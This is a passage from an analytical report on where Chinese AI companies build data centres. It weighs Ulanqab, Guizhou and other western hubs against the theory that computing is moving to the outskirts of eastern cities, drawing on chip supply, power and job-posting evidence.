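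The chips there are probably Huawei's. Bloomberg's source didn't name the supplier, but Tom's Hardware notes that Z.AI reportedly trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Z.AI has also been unable to buy Nvidia chips legally since January 2025, when the US government put it on a trade blacklist. If both reports are accurate, Z.AI has already pre-trained a leading model on Huawei hardware and has no legal alternative, so it is the most likely of these developers to use a new site full of Chinese chips for pre-training.

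Some of the site will probably serve users anyway. Z.AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in March that the company was speeding up its switch to domestic chips because demand for computing had risen since February, according to Reuters' *Zhipu Accelerates Pivot to Chinese Chips Amid that Nation's AI Boom* (2026). Other developers are also short of computing for their users. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July, after it launched Kimi K3, so that it could keep serving existing ones. A developer in that position would find it hard to reserve a new data centre for training.

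### What Envision has opened

Envision, a Chinese company that makes wind turbines and batteries, opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. In its press release, Envision (2026) calls the 120,000-square-metre main building the world's largest single AI data centre building. The company designed it for up to a million AI chips and a million petaflops "at full build-out". 陆 (2026) reports a planned power capacity of 2 gigawatts in *远景科技乌兰察布超级算力枢纽投产，总规划电力容量2GW*. By October, Envision planned to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, according to ifeng's *远景集团计划2028年底建成乌兰察布3吉瓦数据中心* (2026).

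None of these figures describes what is installed, but Ulanqab's official totals give a rough upper limit:

| Date | Computing in petaflops |
|---|---|
| Ulanqab, end of 2025 | 125,000 |
| Ulanqab, mid-2026 | 165,000 |
| Ulanqab, October 2026 | 190,000 |
| Ulanqab, target for the end of 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Envision's campus, when complete | 1,000,000 |

The city added 25,000 petaflops between the middle of the year and late October. Even if every new chip went to Envision's campus, the campus would have had only 2.5% of its planned computing. The city may not have counted the campus yet, but the campus had little computing to add. Envision handed the first phase over to a customer only in late October, a company manager told the *China Securities Journal*. So the campus Envision opened in August was mostly a building and its power supply.

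Envision provides the land, electricity and buildings but runs no computers itself, and its tenants bring their own chips. Zheng Zihao, who manages its data-centre business, told Bloomberg Television that the company had secured agreements for use of the site until 2029 or 2030. Self-driving companies and content-generation companies were also discussing leases, according to ifeng. Envision hasn't publicly named a frontier developer as a tenant.

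In its publicity, the company calls the campus a "token factory" and says Ulanqab's low latency suits online work that needs quick answers, which suggests the campus is meant for inference. But in Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, talks of training on up to a million chips at once. That would be more than six times the number of chips in DeepSeek's order. Tian was explaining why such a site needs its own wind farms and power lines, and he did not suggest that a customer has planned a run of this size.

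### ByteDance and Alibaba

The evidence on the two largest companies' new sites is weaker. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists ByteDance as building in Datong and Ulanqab, and Alibaba as expanding in Hangzhou, Nantong and Heyuan. Blackridge sells information about construction projects, and it is unclear how it confirmed these plans.

If the list is right, ByteDance is building at two sites near Beijing, one inside a hub and one outside. Distance from Beijing explains that choice better than the hub map does. Alibaba's new sites are all in the east: one in its home city of Hangzhou, one about 200 km away in Jiangsu, and one about 150 km from Shenzhen. DeepSeek is also based in Hangzhou but is building elsewhere, so a company's home city doesn't determine where it builds.

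Alibaba already has large sites in Zhangbei and Ulanqab, and its cloud business needs to be near customers in many cities, so its eastern expansion may have little to do with training. DeepSeek has far fewer data centres, so it can choose a new site mainly for its power supply.

### Where forecasters expect the growth

BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research business, published a forecast of China's data-centre capacity on 8 September 2026. It found that more than half of the planned capacity was in north and northwest China, including Inner Mongolia. BloombergNEF expects this region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and other established urban areas as the country's largest source of computing by 2028, according to The Star. That forecast is for the whole region, not Inner Mongolia alone.

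Most of China's computing will also be outside the region. BloombergNEF thinks the region could have a third of the capacity in active use by 2030. It currently ranks the Yangtze River Delta, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, as the best place to build, taking into account network connections, land permits and available energy. High electricity prices and energy quotas should slow growth there over time, but given its ranking, the delta will probably still have room for many clusters of 10,000 or 50,000 chips.

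BloombergNEF's forecast covers all data centres, only some of which do AI work. BloombergNEF expects their total electricity use to rise by 151% to 329 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, which implies a starting point of about 131 billion. CAICT's estimate for 2024 was already 166 billion, so BloombergNEF probably counts fewer facilities. This makes its regional shares hard to compare with the official ones.

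A map by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, shows data centres concentrated even more heavily in the west. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with smaller ones in the Yangtze River Delta and Guangdong. The map is based on public sources, so it probably over-represents places that publicise large projects and misses data centres in older eastern buildings. Carnegie also cites reports that more data centres will go to Qinghai and Xinjiang, where wind and solar farms often produce more power than the grid can take. Neither has a hub, so developers who built there would be following surplus electricity outside the hubs.

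### Why many plans will shrink or slip

Local governments sign agreements much faster than companies install chips. By August Ulanqab had signed 89 data-centre projects, according to 陆. By late October its main high-tech zone alone had signed 109, worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to Zhang. That is nearly as much as the planned investment Trivium China reported in May for all of Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* describes agreements worth more than three times as much as all the projects operating in the region in May.

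Officials have good reasons to announce large numbers, since they compete for investment. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that some of China's major cities were losing new data centres to towns and counties in 2026. A local government gives up little by signing an agreement, and doing so makes the area look more attractive to other companies. Some projects with signed agreements may never be built, because the central government now requires large projects to get national approval before construction starts.

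The same computing capacity can also be announced more than once, as when a landlord announces a campus, a developer announces that it will rent there, and the city adds both to its total. As far as anyone has reported, DeepSeek and Envision have separate projects in Ulanqab. But if DeepSeek rented space from Envision until its own campus was finished, adding the two figures would overstate the growth.

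Chips are the main obstacle. DeepSeek's and Z.AI's sites would each need about 700,000 Ascend 910Cs to fill, and Envision says its site would need a million chips. The total is about 2.4 million chips, or three years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate. Newer chips may use more power, so the sites may need fewer of them, but many other companies want them too. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already using over 93% of its capacity for its most advanced reliable process, and high-speed memory was scarce. Some halls at these sites will probably stay partly empty into 2028 or later.

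Nearly every large site is described as being for "training and inference". In April 2026, Alibaba and China Telecom opened a data centre in southern China with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Joshi, 2026) describes it this way too. The companies say it can support models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Based on ChinaTalk's rating of Alibaba's chips, the site has roughly the computing power of 1,500 H100s. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, it would need about 11 weeks to train V3 and more than seven months to train V4. The description is accurate, since the site could train a model, but it is weak evidence that a company will train its next flagship model there.

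### Where the jobs are

Job advertisements give a different kind of evidence, because a company has to be fairly honest in them to attract the right people. For Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied the advertisements of six developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.AI, ByteDance and Alibaba. They looked for clues about the companies' chips, products, computing and locations. The postings all came from a single day, 23 June 2026, so the study shows where the companies wanted to hire that summer, which may differ from where their existing staff work.

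Of the postings that gave a location, 93% named Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, and 63% named Beijing. Postings that listed several cities count towards each. Hiring was less concentrated than in the US, where about 85% of postings at the leading AI companies were in San Francisco. Some of the other 7% were abroad rather than in the Chinese interior. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco and others in cities such as London, Singapore and Dubai.

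The postings also show that start-ups that used to rent computing are beginning to build their own. MiniMax wanted people to help develop its own data centres. Moonshot was hiring staff to buy cloud computing and procure data centres, and one of its postings described coordinating public cloud services with computing centres it had built itself. The study doesn't report where these centres are or will be.

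Wu and colleagues found DeepSeek advertising a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. In August Global Times reported a DeepSeek opening for a senior engineer to operate and maintain a data centre in Ulanqab, which may be the same job. The listing is the best public evidence of DeepSeek's interest in the city because it comes from the company itself, whereas reports of the campus and the chip order come from unnamed sources.

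One job advertisement is weak evidence of a gigawatt campus. At the staffing level ChinaTalk assumes, DeepSeek's campus would need about 1,250 people, but the company had only 47 job postings of any kind in June. Perhaps it was too early to hire, or contractors will do most of the work. The senior engineer might equally be needed to look after machines that DeepSeek already rents in the city.

The job openings fit the prediction that developers can move their machines without moving their researchers. DeepSeek wanted someone to keep machines running in Ulanqab, but the companies have a strong reason to keep the people who design models in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American developers, and nearly 20% of the Chinese developers' open engineering jobs were for students and recent graduates. They recruit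 largely from universities, and many of the best universities are in or near these three cities. Data-centre operators in the 2021 survey hired few people straight from university. Because the two kinds of workers are recruited from different places, a developer gains little by moving them to the same location.

A lack of job postings in a place doesn't prove that a developer has no machines there. ByteDance rents nearly all its data centres, and the landlord may employ the technicians. The study also seems to cover mainly ByteDance's and Alibaba's model teams, Seed and Qwen, so it could miss openings in their cloud businesses. Wu and colleagues found no mention of foreign cloud computing in the postings, although both companies had reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia the year before. Training in Gansu or Ningxia could also go unmentioned.

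The postings also suggest which work will move first. ByteDance was looking for engineers to speed up inference on Nvidia chips, and in another posting it preferred candidates who had worked with Ascends or other Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues' best guess was that Chinese developers often used domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released a week later, was an exception, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 may be another. Developers that still prefer Nvidia chips for pre-training will probably move inference and some reinforcement learning to the new halls of Huawei hardware in Inner Mongolia well before they move their largest training runs there.

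## Why hubs with the same status fared differently

Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia have had the same official status since 2021, and the plan gives their clusters the same kinds of work to pursue. The four hubs have still attracted different tenants, so their status didn't decide where AI companies put their chips. Alibaba, Huawei and VNET have large sites in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, and DeepSeek is planning one there, while Zhongwei in Ningxia has depended mostly on state telecom companies.

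The two halves of the Inner Mongolia cluster, Ulanqab and Horinger New Area near Hohhot, are an even closer comparison because they share a provincial government, the same status in the plan, cold weather and cheap power. Yet in 2024 Sinocities found that Ulanqab seemed to have drawn more private investment, while Hohhot relied more on state telecom companies and national banks. Huawei and ByteDance have since built or planned large sites near Hohhot, so the gap has probably narrowed. Neither national nor provincial policy easily explains the original gap, but Ulanqab is about 100 km nearer Beijing, and its officials had been courting private technology companies for years.

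### Ulanqab's head start

Ulanqab has fewer than 2 million people and used to be known mainly for its potatoes. In 2013 the city government signed an agreement with Huawei to build a cloud data centre, according to Huanqiu's *打造“Token之都”,华为云助力乌兰察布成为绿色AI算力新高地*. Officials later went to Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, to learn how that city had attracted data centres, according to Interconnected's 2022 newsletter article *Why China's Road to Self Driving Goes Through Inner Mongolia*. They copied Guiyang's idea of offering cheap data labelling alongside the data centres. In 2020 workers in Ulanqab earned 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a month for marking objects in pictures used to train AI.

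In 2017 the city began laying two direct fibre cables to Beijing, although its industrial park had very few technology companies to use them, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). A signal now takes 4.2 milliseconds to reach Beijing and return. That implies about 420 km of fibre each way, which is plausible for a city about 350 km from the capital. Each pair of fibres can carry 8,000 gigabits a second, so a developer with a whole pair to itself could send a two-terabyte model to Beijing in two seconds. Many customers share the cables, but a more remote city would struggle to match this connection.

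Large companies arrived soon afterwards. Alibaba broke ground in 2018, and Apple signed an agreement the same year. Apple started construction in March 2019 and opened its data centre in December 2020, according to Data Center Map's *Apple Ulanqab Data Center*. An industry alliance had already rated Ulanqab the most suitable city in China for data-centre investment, according to China Daily's *Four industries support quality development in Ulaanqab* (2018). All of this happened before the government named the hubs in May 2021.

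In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the Guangzhou carmaker XPeng and Alibaba's cloud business announced a computing centre in Ulanqab for training self-driving software. Its 600 petaflops would equal only about 600 H100s at 16-bit precision, so it was not a frontier language-model project. Ulanqab is about 2,000 km from Guangzhou, and the NDRC had suggested that the Guangdong hub send its work to Guizhou, which is less than half as far away. XPeng probably ended up in Ulanqab because Alibaba already had a data centre there.

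### What changed after 2023

Hub status didn't immediately bring a rush of new data centres. A VNET manager who visited in 2022 to look for a site found the area "relatively desolate", he told Xinhua (*From potato capital to token city*, 2026). Alibaba didn't run out of capacity in the city until late 2023, when demand jumped, according to Caixin Global.

The number of projects then rose quickly. China Daily reported 31 data centres at the start of 2024 (*31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'*, 2024) and over 50 by May 2025. Caixin Global counts 84 projects at the end of 2025, but some of the later ones exist only on paper, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. The growth began two years after designation and about a year after ChatGPT's release, so demand for AI explains the timing better than the hub plan does.

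Wired reported in August 2026 that companies had committed to 12.5 gigawatts of data centres in Ulanqab. That is about half the capacity of all China's completed data centres, and 12 times the average power that the city's computing industry expects to draw in 2026. VNET's projects there account for 1.3 gigawatts of planned IT power. Epoch AI expects the VNET campus it tracks to have 700 megawatts running by the third quarter of 2027, so companies should build at least some of what they have committed to.

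Alibaba operates nearly half of the city's data centres, according to Caixin Global. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's campus, which implies that this one site has about two-thirds of the city's AI computing. Caixin may be counting buildings, and many of Alibaba's could hold ordinary cloud servers. Alibaba might also rent space from VNET, in which case both figures could be right and Epoch AI's guess that ByteDance uses the campus would be at least partly wrong.

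Xinhua makes the broadest claim about training, reporting that Ulanqab has taken on 75,000 petaflops of work from Beijing, supporting large-model training for companies such as ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu. Several companies share that computing power, so it almost certainly isn't a single cluster. If it were, it could pre-train V4 in under five days at the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run. Xinhua names no models, and the uses it lists are computer vision, self-driving and film rendering, none of which requires a frontier language model.

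It is more likely than not that DeepSeek does some training in Inner Mongolia, though this may be reinforcement learning or adjusting finished models. A US official accused the company of training on smuggled chips there. A Chinese state news agency had good reason not to support that accusation, but it also reports that DeepSeek trains in the region. The two probably relied on different information. In *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?* (2026), the newsletter writer Kevin Xu says that until recently he had assumed DeepSeek's data centres were mostly in Hangzhou or Beijing.

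Wang Chaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's data centres, says cheap electricity was the most decisive factor in the company's choice of Ulanqab, though he also mentions closeness to users and technical needs, Chen reports in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Wang presumably knows how Alibaba decided, so his account is evidence against the view that electricity is too small a cost to matter. But cheap electricity can't be the whole reason, because Zhongwei's is only slightly more expensive and Alibaba has nothing comparable there. Wang also told a Chinese newspaper that the fast connection suited online games and automated share trading, and that engineers from Beijing could reach the site in 100 minutes by train.

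Staffing the site is easier than it would be in a city without an established industry. DeepSeek offered a senior data-centre engineer in Ulanqab 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, or about $25,000 to $50,000 a year. Even the lower end is above the average pay ChinaTalk assumes for data-centre staff. For more routine work, companies can hire local people. Xinhua interviewed a 23-year-old technician who had been a hotel waiter two years earlier and had taken a training course in the city.

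### Why Guizhou attracted different work

Guizhou began attracting data centres in 2013, the same year as Ulanqab, and had stronger support from the central government. Apple, Guizhou's best-known foreign customer, moved most of its Chinese users' data to the Gui'an cluster in 2018 because Chinese law required foreign technology companies to store such data inside the country, as Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?* explains. Storing photographs and messages takes a lot of space but few AI chips.

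Huawei and Tencent have much larger operations in Gui'an. Huawei unveiled its campus there in December 2021, according to Zhang (2024) in *Small and Close or Big and Far Away*. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) calls it Huawei's largest data centre. But when Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs for AI sites as powerful as Huawei's Horinger campus, they found likely matches only in Wuhu and Ulanqab. So the Gui'an campus is probably not Huawei's largest AI site, and much of it must be used for other work.

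Opalinski thinks the government values Guizhou partly because it is remote. In the 1960s and 1970s, Mao's government moved defence factories deep inland to help them survive a war. Officials now describe Guizhou in similar terms, as a "digital vault" for copies of national databases that would keep services running in a crisis. Banks and government agencies have good reasons to keep a spare copy of their data nearly 900 km from Shenzhen, but that distance is a drawback for a developer that wants technicians and researchers close to its chips.

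However, Guizhou has plenty of AI computing, with an official total almost as high as Ulanqab's. The two places differ more in growth. Guizhou's total computing rose by at most 17% in the first eight months of 2026, while Ulanqab's rose by 52% in about ten months. The evidence of frontier training is also weaker for Guizhou, because its provincial newspaper doesn't name the coastal companies that train models there.

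The data centres have done less for Guizhou's people than its officials hoped. The economy grew by 7.4% a year over the past decade, but wages grew more slowly than in every other province except one, according to a Taiwanese research institute cited by The Straits Times. Spending on infrastructure and incentives has also left Guizhou with one of the highest debt burdens in China. Opalinski finds that the province struggles to attract highly qualified people and that much of the local AI work is labelling and cleaning data.

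Ulanqab may have a milder version of this problem. In the first half of 2026, its computing industry used 90% more electricity than a year earlier, but its revenue rose only 12%. Companies such as Alibaba may record most of their sales elsewhere, so a city can host a lot of computing and receive little of the income.

### Zhongwei and Qingyang

The other two western hubs are better tests of the effect of official status, because they had a much smaller data-centre industry before the plan. Sinocities credits the plan with creating new clusters in both. Both were still small in 2024, and Zhongwei was among the slowest to develop. Most of Zhongwei's announced data centres belonged to the three state telecom companies.

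Qingyang had attracted at least one private company, Kingsoft Cloud, while Huawei and the state telecom companies were planning sites there. Its computing capacity then grew quickly, passing 50 exaflops by August 2025. This is the strongest evidence that hub status attracts computing. Qingyang is 900 km from Beijing and has no leading AI developer nearby, so it is hard to see why so much computing would have gone there without the plan.

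In 2022 data centres in the north-west averaged no more than 30% occupancy, compared with over 65% in the east, according to Opalinski, who blames long distances and fibre connections that didn't always perform as promised. He includes Inner Mongolia in the north-west, and his figures are from before the AI boom, so they may be a poor guide to Qingyang or Zhongwei now. Water is a more lasting constraint, because Ningxia and its neighbours are dry. Local studies have also found data centres taking over farmland in places where the soil is already turning to desert.

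The two hubs also seem to lag on green computing, which ought to be a western strength. In *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths*, Li and Yuan (2026) report that an index released at a conference in Hohhot in August 2026 ranked Inner Mongolia, Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and Guizhou ahead of the other five hubs. The hosts had an obvious interest in that result, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

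| Place | Nearest city with a leading developer | Main known tenants | Official computing | Evidence of frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | Beijing, 300 km | Alibaba, Huawei, VNET, Apple | 190 exaflops, over 90% AI | Xinhua names ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, but no models |
| Gui'an, in Guizhou | Shenzhen, 900 km | Huawei, Tencent, Apple | 176 exaflops in the whole province, over 90% AI | Orders from unnamed coastal companies |
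| Qingyang, in Gansu | Beijing, 900 km | Kingsoft Cloud, state telecom companies | Over 50 exaflops in August 2025; AI share not given | One unnamed executive's account of restricted Nvidia chips |
| Zhongwei, in Ningxia | Beijing, 1,000 km | State telecom companies | Target of 800 exaflops by 2027; AI share not given | None for a finished model |
| Datong, in Shanxi (no hub) | Beijing, 260 km | Chindata, mainly for ByteDance | Not given | None, though ByteDance is a likely user |

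### Building without hub status

Datong is the most useful comparison outside the hubs. Chindata has a very large data centre there, slightly closer to Beijing than Ulanqab is. The two cities have nearly everything in common except that only Ulanqab is in a hub. If ByteDance, Chindata's main customer, uses both this site and a campus in Ulanqab, hub status can't have mattered much to its choice of cities.

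Poorer provinces also build data centres without hub status. Officials in Guangxi, on the southern coast, for example, have been promoting data centres in the city of Nanning. Opalinski interprets this as an attempt to avoid losing business to neighbouring Guizhou and Yunnan. Guangxi is close to Guangdong and to customers in Southeast Asia, advantages that don't depend on Beijing's approval.

The most ambitious plans outside the hubs were in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in the far west. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that data centres planned there would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the US bars China from buying. If these were all H100s, they would have nearly as much rated computing power as VNET's campus in Ulanqab and need about 140 megawatts. The plans show that local officials were willing to approve frontier-scale AI centres outside the hubs.

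No good public evidence shows that the projects obtained anywhere near that many chips. A company can list H100s in an application long before it finds a seller, and obtaining that many would have required a far larger smuggling operation than the one that reportedly supplied DeepSeek with several thousand Blackwells. Some of the buildings may now contain Chinese chips or ordinary servers instead. Both provinces have since reported high rates of rack use, so their sites can find customers, but no one has linked a frontier model to either province.

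### The outskirts theory

In July 2026 Irene and Nick argued that China's computing is moving to the outskirts of rich eastern cities, much as it does in other countries, rather than to the west. Beijing's data centres spill over into Hebei, Shanghai's and Hangzhou's into cheaper parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and Shenzhen's into the poorer parts of Guangdong. On this view, the plan gave official hub status to places where companies would have built anyway, and only four of its eight hubs are remote.

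Irene and Nick also think the plan has hurt poorer provinces. A Chinese magazine found in February 2025 that local governments from Guizhou to Xinjiang had rushed to build AI parks, hoping customers would follow. Many of these parks could end up unused, like China's empty housing estates. According to the March 2026 newspaper report Irene and Nick cite, the western hubs are also short of skilled managers and technicians. But they accept that Guizhou and Inner Mongolia might succeed.

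The theory explains a good deal. Hebei has more AI computing than any other province, and much of it is close to Beijing. Wuhu and Pinghu are both within 200 km of Hangzhou. Ulanqab partly fits, since it has done far better than Zhongwei or Qingyang and its main advantage over them is a fast train and a short cable to Beijing. Huanqiu describes Ulanqab as part of the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, which is wrong by the official definition but fairly describes the economics.

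But Ulanqab is unusually distant and large for a suburb. It is 300 km from Beijing, a journey of more than 90 minutes, and in October 2026 it had more than twice as much AI computing capacity as all of Jiangsu had at the end of 2025.

Ulanqab's customers are an even bigger problem for the outskirts theory. If the city were simply an extension of Beijing, most of its work should come from there, but the 75,000 petaflops that Xinhua attributes to Beijing are only 39% of Ulanqab's capacity. Some of the rest may be idle or serve Beijing companies outside the official count, but Alibaba and DeepSeek both have their headquarters in Hangzhou, about 1,350 km away. If the theory were right, they would be expected to build in Wuhu or northern Zhejiang. Alibaba has sites in the east too, but its largest AI base is apparently in Ulanqab.

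The theory fits this evidence better if a data centre needs to be near a large city, but not necessarily the developer's own. Alibaba and DeepSeek have staff in Beijing, and companies from other cities may want an established data-centre area with good connections to any large city. Ulanqab would then be close enough to Beijing to recruit specialists and serve northern users. This version of the theory predicts large sites in Ulanqab, Zhangjiakou and Datong, but it is little help in predicting whether a developer's researchers will be nearby.

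Guizhou is harder to explain, even with the modified version, because it is far from every leading developer yet also has much more AI computing than Jiangsu. Early government support, cheap power and Huawei's and Tencent's decisions to build there seem to have outweighed the distance. Irene and Nick are probably right about where most developers prefer to be, but they underestimate how much computing can be located elsewhere.

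### The case that computing is finally moving west

Others think the plan was early rather than wrong. The Star reports that BloombergNEF analysts call the north and north-west the main growth area for new data centres, and find that power-intensive work that can tolerate delays is leaving the established cities. Wang Chaoyang similarly says companies kept small groups of chips near the coast but have moved clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands west of the Hu Huanyong Line, an imaginary diagonal between China's crowded east and emptier west. He says training is moving west for cheap energy, while inference is moving east towards users.

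Alibaba's own sites support this. Alibaba had its largest base in Zhangjiakou when its main business was ordinary cloud computing, but Ulanqab has overtaken Zhangjiakou in the AI era. Wang says the industry's main shortage has shifted from processors to storage and then to electricity, which would make places with spare grid capacity more attractive. Alibaba can now build a modular data centre in Ulanqab in 100 days, so it can use available power quickly.

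The move was short, though, since Ulanqab is only about 130 km west of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. The Hu Huanyong Line also passes within about 150 km of Beijing, so a company can put its chips on the western side and still be a short train ride from the capital. BloombergNEF's regional forecast is weak evidence for the same reason, because its region combines Ulanqab with places more than 2,000 km further west. A boom in Ulanqab alone could produce much of the forecast growth.

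Policy may be having more effect than it did in 2021. China's new five-year energy plan, released in June 2026, treats computing as electricity demand that officials should connect directly to wind and solar farms. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the government wants data centres to use renewable power that would otherwise be wasted. Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which have the largest clusters on the Carnegie Endowment's map, are among the regions that waste the most renewable power.

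This pattern doesn't show that surplus power attracted the data centres, because the same regions also have cheap land, cold weather, local subsidies and hub status, and the planners chose them partly for their energy. Four western hubs are too few to separate these causes. A single decision by Alibaba could also change the ranking, since the company runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres.

The plan looks more successful than it was because, in Ulanqab, Gui'an and Zhangbei, planners were partly endorsing choices that companies had already made. Comparing these hubs with ordinary provinces would credit the plan with growth that might have happened without it. Qingyang and Zhongwei avoid most of this problem, but two places are too few to measure the effect of designation, and state companies did much of the early building in both.

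Public money may have mattered less than permission to build. According to Stokols, the government had put 44 billion yuan into the plan by August 2024, out of a total investment of over 200 billion. Companies and other investors provided the rest, more than three-quarters of the money, and could put most of it in the hubs they preferred. Companies are still choosing Inner Mongolia. In August 2026, ByteDance's cloud business and others signed 12 new projects with the region, worth a total of 186 billion yuan, The Next Web reports.

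Tencent's AI centre in Ningxia should be a better test than anything in Ulanqab of whether cheap power and policy can move frontier training deep into the west. It will be about 1,900 km from Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen and also far from Beijing, so neither version of the outskirts theory can explain it. If Tencent pre-trains its best models there, the case for cheap power and policy will be much stronger. If it mainly uses the centre to store data and answer users' queries, Ulanqab's success will look more like a result of being near Beijing.
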